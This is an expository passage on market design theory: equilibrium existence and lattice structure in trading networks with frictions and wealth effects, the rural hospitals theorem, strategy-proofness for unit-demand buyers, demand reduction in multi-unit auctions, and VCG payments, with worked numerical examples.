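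Full substitutability extends gross substitutes to such firms. It has two parts:

- if some of a firm's purchases become more expensive, it keeps its other purchases and adds no sales;
- if some of a firm's sales become less lucrative, it keeps its other sales and adds no purchases.

Purchases are thus substitutes for each other, and so are sales, but purchases and sales complement each other. Hatfield and colleagues prove that a used-car dealer who matches cars on offer with customers' requests, and pays a separate preparation cost for each match, satisfies the condition. The condition rules out large fixed costs, economies of scale and some capacity limits. For example, a bakery working at full capacity on white bread may get a chance to sell brown bread at a profit. If it does so, it buys less white flour, so a new sale displaces a purchase.

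To prove that an equilibrium exists, Hatfield and colleagues turn the network into a labour market in which firms are employers and trades are workers. Each firm hires the workers that stand for trades it buys and for trades it *declines to sell*. Because purchases and sales are complements, a firm that buys more tends to decline fewer sales, so the two kinds of workers are ordinary substitutes. Kelso and Crawford's theorem, after some adjustments for impossible combinations, then gives an equilibrium in which each worker is employed by either the buyer or the seller of the trade. The trade takes place only if the buyer employs the worker.

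The same device explains Sun and Yang's result. One can treat the tables as sellers, the chairs as buyers who pay a negative price, and the people who want furniture as intermediaries between them. This leaves no place for a third group of complementary goods. A high price in the network now means an expensive table or a cheap chair, so the lattice still exists, but one end favors the sellers of tables and the other favors the sellers of chairs. In the market where X alone wants a pair worth 11, A costs 11 and B costs 0 at one end, and A costs 0 and B costs 11 at the other.

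### What taxes do to equilibrium

Hatfield and colleagues assume quasi-linear utility and no frictions. In *Trading Networks with Frictions* (2020), Fleiner, Jagadeesan and colleagues drop both assumptions and show that equilibria can then be inefficient.

In one of their examples, two firms each make a good that the other needs. Each firm gains 10 before payments and tax if both trades take place, and neither can carry out one trade without the other. Whoever receives a payment owes 10% of it in tax. If both goods have the same price p, each firm pays p and keeps 0.9p of what it receives, so its net gain is 10 − 0.1p. Any such price from 0 to 100 supports trade, with each firm gaining 10 at a price of 0 and nothing at 100. At 150, neither firm wants to trade, which is also an equilibrium. Both firms prefer the equilibrium at 0 to all the others, which could not happen without frictions such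 as the tax.

A third firm that never trades can stop two other firms from trading. Suppose the third firm would pay up to 300 for firm 1's good. Firm 1 cannot sell to it, because firm 2 supplies firm 1 only if firm 2 gets that good. The third firm is content to go without the good only if the price it faces is at least 300. Firm 1 would then rather sell to the third firm unless firm 2 also pays at least 300. But a payment of 300 costs 30 in tax, and firms 1 and 2 together gain only 20 from trading, so they stop trading.

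Equilibria still exist in such networks if firms' preferences satisfy full substitutability and bounded compensating variations. The second condition puts a limit on the total a firm would pay to carry out any given set of trades rather than not trade. Fleiner and colleagues prove existence by finding approximate equilibria on a grid of prices and then making the grid finer, much as Kelso and Crawford did.

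The arguments for the lattice do not carry over so easily. Duality and submodularity both rely on equilibrium maximising total value, as does the method in *Competitive Equilibrium and Trading Networks*, which finds an efficient set of trades by solving a network flow problem. With taxes or wealth effects, there is no such total to maximise. Demange and Gale's decomposition lemma does not need one, but it relies on counting partners and so applies only when everyone has at most one, which is why Schlegel had to find a different proof.

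### Combining equilibria by counting trades

Schlegel's proof requires two further conditions. Under the law of aggregate demand, a firm's purchases minus its sales do not fall when purchase prices fall. Under the law of aggregate supply, a firm's sales minus its purchases do not fall when sale prices rise.

With quasi-linear utility and no frictions, full substitutability implies both laws. For example, a firm violates the first law if it replaces two workers with a single better one when the better one's salary falls, and such a firm also violates full substitutability at some other salaries. Suppose it values workers 1 and 2 at 3 each and worker 3 at 10, and gets nothing extra from combining worker 3 with the others. If worker 3 costs 7 and the others cost 1 each, it hires workers 1 and 2 for a gain of 4. If worker 1's salary rises to 3, keeping both would bring a gain of only 2, so the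 firm hires worker 3 alone for a gain of 3 and drops worker 2, whose salary has not changed. With wealth effects or frictions, full substitutability need not imply the two laws, so Schlegel has to assume them separately.

His Theorem 1 states that, under full substitutability and the two laws,

- the item-by-item maximum and minimum of any two lists of equilibrium prices are also equilibrium prices;
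- for any equilibrium and any other list of equilibrium prices, some equilibrium at those prices gives every firm the same number of purchases minus sales.

The second part generalizes the rural hospitals theorem. For example, a hospital that hires several doctors hires the same number in every equilibrium, apart from ties.

Let p and p′ be two lists of equilibrium prices, and let p̄ be their item-by-item maximum. Suppose for now that each firm has a single favourite set of trades at p and at p′. The proof for p̄ then has three steps.

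1. *No trade is in excess supply at p̄.* Take a trade that costs the same at p̄ as at p. The other prices are the same or higher at p̄. If the buyer wanted this trade at p, it still wants it at p̄, because its other purchases have become more expensive and its sales more lucrative. If the seller wants the trade at p̄, it already wanted it at p, when its other sales were less attractive and its purchases cheaper. Buyer and seller agreed at p, so if the seller wants the trade at p̄, the buyer does too. The same reasoning, with p′ in place of p, covers all other trades.
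2. *The numbers match.* By the two laws, no firm's purchases minus sales are greater at p̄ than at p. At p these differences add up to zero over all firms, because every trade is one firm's purchase and another's sale. So at p̄ the firms want at most as many purchases as sales in total. Step 1 has already shown that every sale they want has a willing buyer. The two totals must therefore be equal, and the market clears.
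3. *Nobody's difference has changed.* No firm's purchases minus sales rose between p and p̄, and the total is still zero, so no firm's fell either. Comparing p′ with p̄ in the same way proves the rural hospitals theorem for p and p′.

Without the law of aggregate demand, step 2 fails, and buyers may want more at p̄ than sellers can supply. Schlegel gives an example with one firm and three inputs. The sellers of A and B accept any price from 0 upwards, and the seller of C can't deliver at all. The firm can buy nothing, which is worth 0 to it. It can buy A and B for a gain of 2 minus their prices, or all three for a gain of 1/(1 + eˢ), where s is the sum of the three prices. With C at a price of 0, its options are:

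| Prices of A and B | Gain from A and B | Gain from A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

The first two rows are equilibria. In the third row, the firm wants C, which nobody can supply, and raising the price of C does not help because the gain from all three inputs stays above 0 at any price. The seller of A therefore gets 1 in one equilibrium and the seller of B gets 1 in another, but no equilibrium gives both at least 1, so none is best for all the sellers.

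The firm's preferences satisfy full substitutability only because it buys both A and B at every price. It needs the two together, but a rise in the price of A never makes it drop B. Its preferences violate the law of aggregate demand because it buys two inputs when A and B are cheap and three when they are expensive. It would also pay any sum for the three inputs together, which violates bounded compensating variations. The example therefore leaves open whether sellers could disagree in this way if firms' willingness to pay were limited.

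### Ties

Firms are often indifferent at equilibrium prices, and then step 1 does not work as it stands. A firm may have several favourite sets of trades, and the choices that satisfy the inequalities for one firm need not be compatible with those of its partners. Changing all prices slightly so that every firm has a unique favourite may not solve this, because the favourites at the new prices may not form an equilibrium.

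In the working-paper version, Schlegel argues that this remedy would work with quasi-linear utility. The set of equilibrium prices is then convex, so unless it is a single point, there should be other equilibrium prices nearby at which every firm's choice is unique. This argument seems to fail in some markets. If two identical houses are for sale to two identical buyers, the houses must cost the same in every equilibrium, so both buyers are always indifferent between them. The lattice theorem still holds there, by duality. With wealth effects, the set of equilibrium prices need not be convex, as Roth and Sotomayor's wavy utility functions showed.

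Schlegel solves this by changing the prices separately for each firm. Full substitutability and the two laws imply that, for any set of trades a firm is willing to carry out at p, there are prices arbitrarily close to p at which the firm would choose only that set. Schlegel can therefore break each firm's ties in favour of the trades it carries out in equilibrium. From these adjusted prices, Schlegel derives a choice for the firm at p̄ that meets the requirements of steps 1 and 2. The price changes differ between firms, but the requirements refer only to the original equilibria, so we can add up the requirements over all firms as before.

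This solution depends on how full substitutability is defined for ties. Many economists impose the condition only at prices where a firm has a single favourite. With quasi-linear utility this makes no difference, but in general the restricted condition is too weak.

To show this, Schlegel considers a dealer with two suppliers and two customers. The suppliers accept any price from 0 upwards, and the customers each value an item at 2. If the dealer handles one item, its gain is 2 minus the purchase price plus the sale price. If it handles two, its gain is

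4 − eᵃ⁻¹ − e¹⁻ᵇ,

where a is the average purchase price and b is the average sale price. When all four prices are 1, both options give a gain of 2. At any other prices, handling the best single item is strictly better than handling two.

The market has two equilibrium price lists. In one, all prices are 1 and the dealer handles both items. In the other, the dealer buys at 0, sells at 2, and handles one item. Taking the higher of the two prices for each item, the dealer would buy at 1 and sell at 2. This is not an equilibrium, because both suppliers want to sell but the dealer wants only one item.

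The dealer violates full substitutability only because of the tie at prices of 1. Under full substitutability, a firm willing to make two sales should still be willing to when one purchase price falls from 1 to 0, but this dealer then makes only one. A condition that ignores ties does not rule out this behavior. The rural hospitals theorem also fails, because both suppliers sell in the first equilibrium and only one sells in the second. All four suppliers and customers prefer the first equilibrium, since each gains 1 in it and 0 in the second.

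Schlegel repairs such preferences by removing any option that a firm likes best only at isolated prices. This never lowers the firm's gain, because another option is always equally good. In two-sided markets, where nobody both buys and sells, the weak and strong versions of full substitutability are equivalent, so the problem does not arise.

### The best equilibrium for each end of the network

A lattice can be empty or unbounded, so Theorem 1 does not by itself show that any equilibrium is best for one side. Schlegel's Theorem 2 adds the assumption of bounded willingness to pay, meaning that for some number K, no firm buys at a price of K or more or sells at a price of −K or less. Together with full substitutability and the two laws, this assumption implies that one equilibrium is best for all terminal buyers (firms that only buy) and another is best for all terminal sellers (firms that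 only sell). Schlegel proves in the working paper that bounded compensating variations can replace bounded willingness to pay.

The proof starts from the existence theorem of Fleiner and colleagues. No trade takes place at a price above K or below −K, so replacing any such price with the nearer of the two limits affects no one. The remaining equilibrium prices form a bounded lattice. As in one-to-one markets, the lattice has a highest and a lowest member because utility is continuous. Terminal sellers prefer the highest prices, and terminal buyers prefer the lowest.

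Terminal buyers may want any number of goods, and terminal sellers may supply any number. Only Schlegel's Theorem 3, on truthful reporting, limits them to one. But the existence theorem guarantees nothing about how intermediaries fare. A dealer wants to buy at low prices and sell at high ones, so it may dislike both the buyer-optimal and the seller-optimal equilibrium.

The results also apply to exchange economies, where people own some objects, may want several others, and pay the same price for an object whoever sells it. Schlegel turns such an economy into a network by creating one trade for each object and each possible buyer. The owner of an object does not care who buys it, so its price is the highest price among its trades. If preferences satisfy gross substitutes, including at ties, and the law of aggregate demand, equilibrium prices form a lattice with a lowest and a highest member,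 and each person ends up with the same number of objects in every equilibrium, again apart from ties. Schlegel also needs a version of Demange and Gale's full-range assumption for this.

Frictions can make two buyers face different prices for the same object. For example, an owner who pays a higher fee when selling to one buyer may prefer a lower offer from another.

### When wealth turns substitutes into complements

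Goods need not be gross substitutes for an equilibrium to exist when wealth affects demand. Baldwin, Edhan and colleagues (2020), in *The Equilibrium Existence Duality*, describe Martine, who owns a house and plans to replace it with either a spartan or a luxurious one. If the price of her own house rises, she can afford the luxurious one and no longer wants the spartan one. This violates gross substitutes, but only because she has become richer. If one took away enough wealth to keep her utility the same, the price rise would never make her drop the spartan house. Goods that are substitutes after this adjustment to wealth are called net substitutes.

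Baldwin and colleagues prove that net substitutes are enough for an equilibrium to exist when each agent wants at most one unit of each good and some money is essential to everyone. They fix a utility level for each agent and measure each bundle by how little money the agent would need alongside it to reach that level. These measures define an artificial market with quasi-linear utility. Equilibria exist in the original market for every initial distribution of goods and money if and only if they exist in the artificial market for every list of utility levels. To prove that existence in the artificial market implies existence in the original, they imagine an auctioneer who raises the utility levels of agents who spend less than they have and lowers those of agents who spend more. A fixed-point theorem shows that at some utility levels every agent spends exactly what they have.

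The lattice does not carry over in the same way. Each artificial market has its own lattice of equilibrium prices, but two equilibria of the real market usually give people different utilities and so belong to different artificial markets.

A numerical version of Martine's case shows that the lattice can fail. Suppose she has 2 in cash and owns house M. With x in cash left over, her utility is x if she has the spartan house S, 2x if she has the luxurious house L, and x/10 otherwise. The owners of S and L only want to sell and would accept any price. One buyer wants only M and values it at 20, and another wants only L and values it at 12.

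| Prices of M, S and L | Martine's cash after selling M | Her utility with S | Her utility with L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 4 and 11 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| 10, 9 and 11 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 14, 9 and 11 | 16 | 7 | 10 |

In the first two rows, Martine buys S, the other two buyers get M and L, and the market is in equilibrium. The third row takes the higher of the two prices for each item. At these prices, Martine and another buyer both want L, and nobody wants S. Raising prices further doesn't restore equilibrium, because if M costs at least 14 and S at least 9, Martine chooses S only if L costs at least 12.50, and at that price nobody buys L.

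In this market the price of M matters only to Martine and its buyer, so the two people who only sell need not disagree about which equilibrium is best. But suppose there is a fourth house, identical to M, whose owner only wants to sell, and a second buyer who, like the first, values either of these two houses at 20. The identical houses must then have the same price whenever Martine buys S. The fourth owner can get 14 in one equilibrium, and the owner of S can get 9 in another, but no equilibrium gives them both at least that much. So net substitutes guarantee that an equilibrium exists, but not that some equilibrium is best for everybody who only sells.

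## In markets with multi-item traders, who still has no reason to lie?

A buyer who wants only one item can safely report the truth to a buyer-optimal mechanism, even when sellers have many items or dealers buy and resell goods. The same is true of a seller with one item under a seller-optimal mechanism. In a labour market, workers take one job each, so they can safely report the truth to a worker-optimal mechanism even if every firm hires hundreds of them.

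Suppose one supplier can make three items. The first costs 1, the second a further 4 and the third a further 8. Three customers each want one item and value it at 10, 7 and 3. In equilibrium, the supplier sells to customers 1 and 2. The lowest equilibrium price for each of them is 4, because the supplier would not make a second item for less. At that price, customer 1 gains 6 and customer 2 gains 3.

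Because the supplier reports honestly, these two customers cannot both get an item for less than 4, whatever they report. If customer 2 drops out, customer 1 pays only 3, just enough to outbid customer 3, but customer 2 loses the gain of 3. Demange and Gale's theorem does not apply to this market, since each seller in their model has a single item.

### What the theorem says

Schlegel's Theorem 3 covers such markets, and also networks with dealers, wealth effects and taxes. It makes three assumptions:

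- every terminal buyer has unit demand, and can only report preferences with unit demand;
- all other firms, which may trade any number of items, satisfy full substitutability and the laws of aggregate demand and supply, including at ties;
- every firm has bounded willingness to pay.

Under these assumptions, every buyer-optimal mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof for the terminal buyers.

In the mirror result, if each terminal seller supplies at most one item and all other firms meet the conditions above, every seller-optimal mechanism is weakly group strategy-proof for the terminal sellers. Neither result guarantees this for dealers.

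Bounded willingness to pay excludes some ordinary dealers. A dealer who must buy a car before selling it will pay any price for it if a customer pays even more. Schlegel notes that bounded compensating variations can replace this condition without changing the proof about incentives. Such a dealer can meet the new condition because it limits only the net amount the dealer would pay for a set of trades.

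### Why lying does not pay

Schlegel changes the buyers' reports in stages and uses the rural hospitals theorem to show that the changes don't affect which equilibrium is best for the buyers. Demange and Gale count partners instead.

**1. A buyer who overstates the value of staying out ends up without a trade.** Suppose a buyer gets utility b in the buyer-optimal equilibrium, then claims that staying out is worth slightly more than b and changes nothing else. If the buyer still traded in some equilibrium, that trade would be worth more than b. The same prices and trades would also be an equilibrium for the original report, where staying out has a lower value. But b is the most the buyer can get in any equilibrium for that report.

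In the market with three buyers and two items, buyer 1 gets A for 5 and gains 5. If buyer 1 claims that staying out is worth 5.50, then by that claim A is worth only 4.50 more to them than staying out, and buyer 3 gets A instead.

Unit demand ensures that the new report still satisfies gross substitutes. A similar report from a buyer who wants several items could violate the condition. Suppose the buyer values A and B at 3 each and at 6 together, and claims that staying out is worth 4. When each item costs 0.50, the buyer takes both for a gain of 5. If the price of A rises to 2, buying both gives 3.50 and buying B alone gives 2.50. Both are less than 4, so the buyer stays out, dropping B even though its price has not changed. An equilibrium may then not exist, and the next step needs one.

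**2. Raising a trade's reported utility only at prices where it already gives more than b does not change the buyer-optimal equilibrium.** Let E be the buyer-optimal equilibrium for the original report, and suppose the buyer raises the reported utility of one trade, t, in this way. At the prices in E, t gives at most b, so its reported utility there is unchanged and E is still an equilibrium. To show that E is also still buyer-optimal, let E′ be the buyer-optimal equilibrium for the new report.

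- If the buyer does not carry out t in E′, or does so at a price where t gives at most b, then E′ was already an equilibrium before the change. No terminal buyer can like it better than E.
- Otherwise, the buyer carries out t in E′ at a price where it gave more than b before the change. Return to the old report, and let the buyer claim that staying out is worth more than b but less than t at this price. By step 1, the buyer does not trade in any equilibrium. Take one of these equilibria, and let the buyer also refuse every trade except t. It remains an equilibrium, because the buyer was not trading anyway. But E′ is an equilibrium for this report too, and in E′ the buyer trades and strictly prefers that to staying out. This contradicts the rural hospitals theorem, by which a buyer who trades in one equilibrium trades in all of them, apart from ties.

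Buyer 1 would gain more than 5 from item B only if its price were below 1. Buyer 1 could report an extremely high utility from buying B at 0.50 without changing the lowest equilibrium prices, which are 5 and 3. This report is not quasi-linear, because it raises the value of B only when B is cheap. The proof therefore uses reports with wealth effects even if everyone's true utility is quasi-linear.

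This argument requires unit demand. Extending it to a package would require a buyer to report that they would accept only the whole package or nothing. That report treats the goods as complements, so the rural hospitals theorem would no longer apply.

**3. A successful group lie would produce an equilibrium that the liars prefer to the buyer-optimal one.** If a group lies and every member gains, each liar ends up with exactly one trade, because of unit demand. Starting from the true preferences, we can raise the utility of that trade for each liar in turn, as in step 2, until it is the liar's favourite at the prices that the lie produced. By step 2, the honest buyer-optimal equilibrium remains buyer-optimal after every change. But the outcome of the lie is now also an equilibrium, since each liar gets a favourite trade and everybody else reported honestly. All the liars strictly prefer it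 to the buyer-optimal equilibrium, which contradicts buyer-optimality.

Schlegel writes out this last step for a lie by all the terminal buyers together, but the same argument works for any smaller group, since only the liars' reports need to change. As in the one-to-one case, it does not matter which equilibrium the mechanism selects after the lie.

### When other buyers want several items

Theorem 3 requires unit demand from every terminal buyer, even the honest ones, so it doesn't directly establish whether single-item buyers still have no reason to lie when they compete with a buyer who wants several items. Schlegel does not discuss this mixed case, but the proof covers it because Steps 1 to 3 use unit demand only for the buyers who lie. An honest buyer who wants several items can be treated like any other multi-item firm, provided their preferences meet the same conditions.

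Theorem 3 gives the same answer if we add an imaginary trade in which the multi-item buyer would sell something to a new firm, and make this sale infeasible. The buyer can now sell in principle and no longer counts as a terminal buyer, so the theorem allows them to buy any number of items. The trade never takes place, so the equilibria for the real goods stay the same.

For example, suppose three identical items are for sale, with reservation prices of 0. Buyer M values a first item at 6, a second at 3 and a third at 2. Buyers S and T want one item each and value it at 5 and 4. In equilibrium, each buyer gets one item, and the lowest price is 3, where M is indifferent about buying a second. If S and T both bought at a lower price, M would want at least two items, and demand would exceed the three available. So S and T cannot both gain while M is honest.

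### If the substitutes condition ignores ties

Schlegel's Corollary 1 extends the guarantee to firms that meet only the weak versions of full substitutability and the two laws. These weak versions ignore ties. The lattice property and the rural hospitals theorem can then fail, but a mechanism still exists that always selects a competitive equilibrium and is group strategy-proof for single-item terminal buyers.

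The mechanism first removes from each firm's preferences the options that the firm likes best only at isolated prices. It then selects the buyer-optimal equilibrium of this modified market, which is also an equilibrium of the original market. Theorem 3 applies to the modified market, so terminal buyers gain nothing by lying.

The corollary guarantees that honesty is safe, but the buyers may have to give up an equilibrium of the original market that they all prefer to the selected one. In Schlegel's example of a dealer with two suppliers and two customers, the repair removes the equilibrium in which each customer gains 1. The dealer then sells a single item for 2, and neither customer gains anything.

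### Workers who take one job

In a labour market, the workers are the terminal sellers and salaries are the prices. Each worker takes at most one job, cares which firm it is with, and may negotiate a different salary with each firm. Schlegel shows that the worker-optimal mechanism is group strategy-proof for workers if firms treat workers as gross substitutes and satisfy the law of aggregate demand, and if willingness to pay is bounded on both sides. The result allows for wealth effects and for firms that cannot hire certain combinations of workers. For example, it covers a hospital that must employ between five and ten doctors, provided its preferences meet the other conditions.

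Economists first proved such results for markets in which salaries come from a finite list and nobody is indifferent between two options. In *Matching with Contracts*, Hatfield and Milgrom (2005) described each possible job as a contract between a worker and a firm, which can also specify terms such as the salary. They introduced a version of the law of aggregate demand for this setting, under which a firm never hires fewer workers when more contracts become available. If firms satisfy this law and treat workers as substitutes, honesty is a dominant strategy for workers in a procedure where workers make the offers.

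The usual proof for discrete salaries resembles Schlegel's. An outcome is stable here if no worker wants to leave a job, no firm wants to dismiss a worker, and no firm and worker would both rather sign a new contract with each other. Suppose a worker could lie to get a contract x that is better than what they would get by being honest.

1. If the worker instead names x as the only acceptable contract, the outcome of the lie is still stable.
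2. By the rural hospitals theorem, the worker then has a job in every outcome that is stable for this report.
3. Now suppose that the worker reports their true ranking but stops after x. If this left them unemployed, the outcome would also be stable for the report that names only x, which contradicts step 2. So the shortened list gets the worker x or something better.
4. That outcome is still stable when the worker adds the less attractive contracts at the end of the list. The best stable outcome for the full, honest list is therefore at least as good as x, which contradicts the assumption that lying was better.

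*Group incentive compatibility for matching with contracts* (Hatfield and Kojima, 2009) extends the guarantee to groups of doctors under the same conditions. It follows that no allocation acceptable to every doctor and hospital is strictly better for all the doctors than the doctor-optimal stable one. If one existed, the doctors could all get their contracts in it by each listing only that contract.

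When salaries can take any value, ties are unavoidable because equilibrium salaries often leave some firm or worker indifferent. *Strategy-proofness of worker-optimal matching with continuously transferable utility* (Jagadeesan, Kominers and Rheingans-Yoo, 2018) adapts the discrete proof to this case. It assumes quasi-linear utility and replaces the rural hospitals theorem with a "Lone Wolf" theorem, which says that an agent who does not trade in one equilibrium gains nothing in any equilibrium.

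With quasi-linear utility, any equilibrium prices support any equilibrium assignment. So if a worker is unemployed in one equilibrium, that assignment is also an equilibrium at the salaries from any other. The worker therefore cannot gain from taking a job at those salaries. This argument doesn't require firms to treat workers as substitutes, although that condition is useful for guaranteeing that a worker-optimal equilibrium exists.

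Assignments and salaries combine less freely when there are wealth effects, so Schlegel has to derive the rural hospitals theorem from full substitutability and the laws of aggregate demand and supply.

| Result | Possible salaries | Ties | Who cannot gain by lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatfield and Milgrom | A finite list | Excluded | Any single worker |
| Hatfield and Kojima | A finite list | Excluded | Any group of workers |
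| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Any amount, with quasi-linear utility | Allowed | Any single worker |
| Schlegel | Any amount, with wealth effects and frictions | Allowed | Any group of workers |

### A firm that replaces two workers with one

All these proofs rely on some version of the rural hospitals theorem. Without the law of aggregate demand, that theorem can fail, and workers may gain by lying even if every firm treats them as substitutes. *On group strategy-proof mechanisms for a many-to-one matching model* (Martínez, Massó and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with three firms, four workers and no salaries.

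The firms rank the groups of workers they would accept as follows, from best to worst:

- Firm 1: workers 1 and 2 together, 2, 1, 4.
- Firm 2: worker 3, workers 2 and 4 together, workers 1 and 2 together, 4, 1, 2.
- Firm 3: worker 4, 1, 3.

When workers are honest, the worker-optimal matching comes from rounds of applications in which each rejected worker applies to the next firm on their list.

| Round | Applications | Decision |
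|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers 1, 2 and 4 to firm 2; worker 3 to firm 3 | Firm 2 rejects worker 1 |
| 2 | Worker 1 to firm 3 | Firm 3 rejects worker 3 |
| 3 | Worker 3 to firm 2 | Firm 2 rejects workers 2 and 4 |
| 4 | Workers 2 and 4 to firm 1 | Firm 1 rejects worker 4 |
| 5 | Worker 4 to firm 3 | Firm 3 rejects worker 1 |
| 6 | Worker 1 to firm 1 | Firm 1 keeps workers 1 and 2 |

In round 3, firm 2 gives up two workers to hire one. This violates the law of aggregate demand, because the firm hires fewer people when it has more applicants. It does not violate substitutability, which only requires that a firm still wants a worker when others become unavailable.

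Martínez and colleagues show that all four workers gain if workers 1 and 2 apply only to firm 2, worker 3 only to firm 3, and worker 4 only to firm 1.

| | True ranking of firms | Firm if all are honest | Firm after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker 2 | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Worker 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Worker 4 | 2, 1, 3 | 3 | 1 |

Worker 4 can also bring about the same result alone, so strategy-proofness fails even for a single worker. If worker 4 applies only to firm 1 and the others are honest, firm 2 receives applications from workers 1 and 2 and keeps both. Worker 3 stays at firm 3. No firm rejects anyone, so the process ends after one round.

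The rural hospitals theorem fails in exactly the way that would allow this. When worker 4 names only firm 1, there are two stable matchings:

- worker 4 works for firm 1, workers 1 and 2 work for firm 2, and worker 3 works for firm 3;
- worker 4 has no job, worker 2 works for firm 1, worker 3 works for firm 2, and worker 1 works for firm 3.

Worker 4 has a job in the first matching but not in the second, so step 2 of the proof for discrete salaries fails. Firm 2 also has two workers in the first matching but only one in the second.

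Under the separability condition that Martínez and colleagues use to restore group strategy-proofness, every acceptable worker improves a firm's workforce until its positions are full. The firm therefore hires as many acceptable applicants as it has room for. More applicants never lead it to hire fewer people, so the law of aggregate demand holds.

Hatfield and Milgrom show that profit-maximising firms also satisfy the law of aggregate demand when workers are substitutes. So firm 2's behaviour would be surprising in a firm that maximises profit and treats workers as substitutes at every salary. It is more plausible in an employer that has other aims or whose demand depends on its wealth.

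A group of workers may be able to profit from lying even when no single worker can. Kasuya (2021), in *Group incentive compatibility and welfare for matching with contracts*, studies hospitals that meet a weaker condition, observable substitutability, which requires them to treat contracts as substitutes only along sequences of offers that can arise while doctors apply. In the cumulative offer mechanism, doctors propose contracts one after another, and hospitals choose from all the proposals they have received so far. Kasuya shows that this mechanism may fail to be group strategy-proof even when it is strategy-proof for each doctor. Its outcome is still weakly Pareto efficient, meaning that no other outcome would be better for everyone.

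## Why does a buyer who wants several goods gain by lying?

A buyer who wants several units can gain by asking for fewer, because lower demand reduces the price of the units they still buy. Suppose an auctioneer sells two identical units with reservation prices of 0. Buyer 1 values a first unit at 10 and a second at 7. Buyer 2 wants one unit and values it at 6. If both are honest, the lowest equilibrium price is 6, because they would want three units in total at any lower price. If buyer 1 claims to want only one unit, each buyer gets one and the price falls to 0.

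| | Both honest | Buyer 1 claims to want one unit |
|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | 6 | 0 |
| Buyer 1's gain | 17 − 12 = 5 | 10 |
| Buyer 2's gain | 0 | 6 |
| Revenue | 12 | 0 |
| Total value | 17 | 16 |

Economists call this demand reduction. It takes only one liar, and it works even though both buyers' preferences satisfy gross substitutes.

### The price of the second unit

Buyer 1 could get one unit for nothing, but to get both they must outbid buyer 2, which raises the price of each unit to 6. The second unit therefore adds 12 to what buyer 1 pays, but it is worth only 7 to them.

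We can also think of buyer 1 as two single-item buyers, one who values a unit at 10 and one who values it at 7. When everyone is honest, they gain 4 and 1. If the second pretends to want nothing, they gain 10 and 0. This is consistent with group strategy-proofness because the second buyer loses, and both would benefit only if the first paid the second to lie. But buyer 1 collects both gains, so lying raises the total from 5 to 10. This is why Schlegel limits the guarantee for terminal buyers to those who want one item.

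After the lie, both buyers are strictly better off than in the buyer-optimal equilibrium. Demange and Gale proved that this is impossible when each buyer wants only one item, because any two items with positive prices then have at least three interested buyers. Here the two units have only two interested buyers, one of whom wants both.

Buyer 1 gains by lying whichever equilibrium the mechanism selects. An honest buyer 1 gains at most 5 in any equilibrium. If they claim to want only one unit and to value it at 1, every equilibrium price is between 0 and 1, and they gain at least 9. So no equilibrium-selecting mechanism is strategy-proof for buyers who may want several units.

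A buyer can even profit by hiding their interest in an item that they would not have won. Gul and Stacchetti (2000), in *The English Auction with Differentiated Commodities*, extend the ascending auction to buyers with gross substitutes preferences and illustrate it with two different items:

| | Item A | Item B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer X | 8 | 9 | 12 |
| Buyer Y | 6 | 8 | 14 |

The auction ends at prices of 6 for A and 7 for B, with A going to X and B to Y. Y gains only 1, because its demand for A has raised the price of B. Y would pay up to 6 to have A as well as B, which keeps the price of A at 6, and at that price X would rather have B unless B costs at least 7. If Y claims to have no use for A, the lowest equilibrium prices fall to 0 for A and 4 for B, and Y gets B for a gain of 4.

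### Auctions that charge the highest losing bid

In a uniform-price auction of m identical units, buyers submit a separate bid for each unit they want. The m highest bids win, and every unit sells at the highest losing bid. If no buyer bids more for a later unit than for an earlier one, this price is the lowest equilibrium price of the reported market, because at any lower price buyers would demand more than m units.

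Vickrey recommended this rule in 1961 for bidders who each want one unit. He warned in the next paragraph that the result fails when bidders want more than one (List and Lucking-Reiley 2000, *Demand Reduction in Multiunit Auctions*). Many economists overlooked the warning, and several recommended the uniform-price format for selling government debt.

Engelbrecht-Wiggans and Kahn showed in 1998 that bidders who want up to two units should bid honestly for the first and no more than their value for the second. The auctioneer may earn nothing. Suppose two units are for sale, and two buyers each value a first unit at 10 and a second at 7. If both bid honestly, each gets one unit for 7. If both instead bid 0 for the second unit, each gets one for free. Neither has a reason to bid more, because winning both units would require outbidding the other's 10, and the two would then cost 20, more than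 the 17 they are worth to the buyer.

### What VCG payments would change

Under VCG, buyer 1 in the first example would get both units for 6, the value buyer 2 loses, and would gain 11. When the units are identical, for the first unit a winner pays the highest losing bid made by anyone else, for the second unit the second-highest, and so on, so buyer 1 pays 6 for one unit and 0 for the other. The calculation doesn't use the winner's own bids, so asking for fewer units cannot make the others cheaper.

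Ausubel designed an ascending auction that charges these amounts. Whenever the other buyers' demand falls below the number of units available, a buyer "clinches" a unit at the current price. At a price of 0, buyer 2 wants only one of the two units, so buyer 1 clinches the other for free. When the price reaches 6, buyer 2 drops out, and buyer 1 clinches the second unit for 6.

The disadvantage is that the units no longer have a common price. Buyer 1 pays an average of 3 per unit, while buyer 2 gets nothing despite being willing to pay 5 for one unit. No single price per unit would make both buyers content with this outcome, so VCG does not select a competitive equilibrium here.

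VCG also doesn't stop buyers from gaining by lying together, as the earlier package example showed, and this can happen even when goods are substitutes. If the two buyers who each value a first unit at 10 and a second at 7 report honestly, each gets one unit and pays 7, because each deprives the other of a second unit. A buyer who claims to want only one unit doesn't change their own payment, but lowers the other buyer's to 0. If both do this, each gains 10 instead of 3.

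### How large can the gain be?

Gul and Stacchetti (1999) prove in *Walrasian Equilibrium with Gross Substitutes* that a buyer's VCG payment is never more than the cost of their bundle at the lowest equilibrium prices, and can be less. In the two-unit example, buyer 1 pays 6 under VCG and 12 at the lowest equilibrium prices. In the example with items A and B, X pays 6 either way, but Y pays 4 under VCG and 7 at those prices.

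This gap limits what a buyer can gain by lying alone. Suppose a lie gets a buyer some bundle at equilibrium prices.

1. The VCG payment for that bundle depends only on what the other buyers report. By Gul and Stacchetti's inequality, it is no more than what the buyer pays after the lie.
2. The same lie would therefore have been at least as profitable under VCG, where no lie is better than honesty.
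3. So the liar gains at most what an honest buyer gains under VCG. Compared with honesty at the lowest equilibrium prices, the improvement is at most the gap between the two payments.

Buyer 1 gains 5 of its gap of 6 by asking for one unit, and Y gains all of its gap of 3 by hiding its interest in A.

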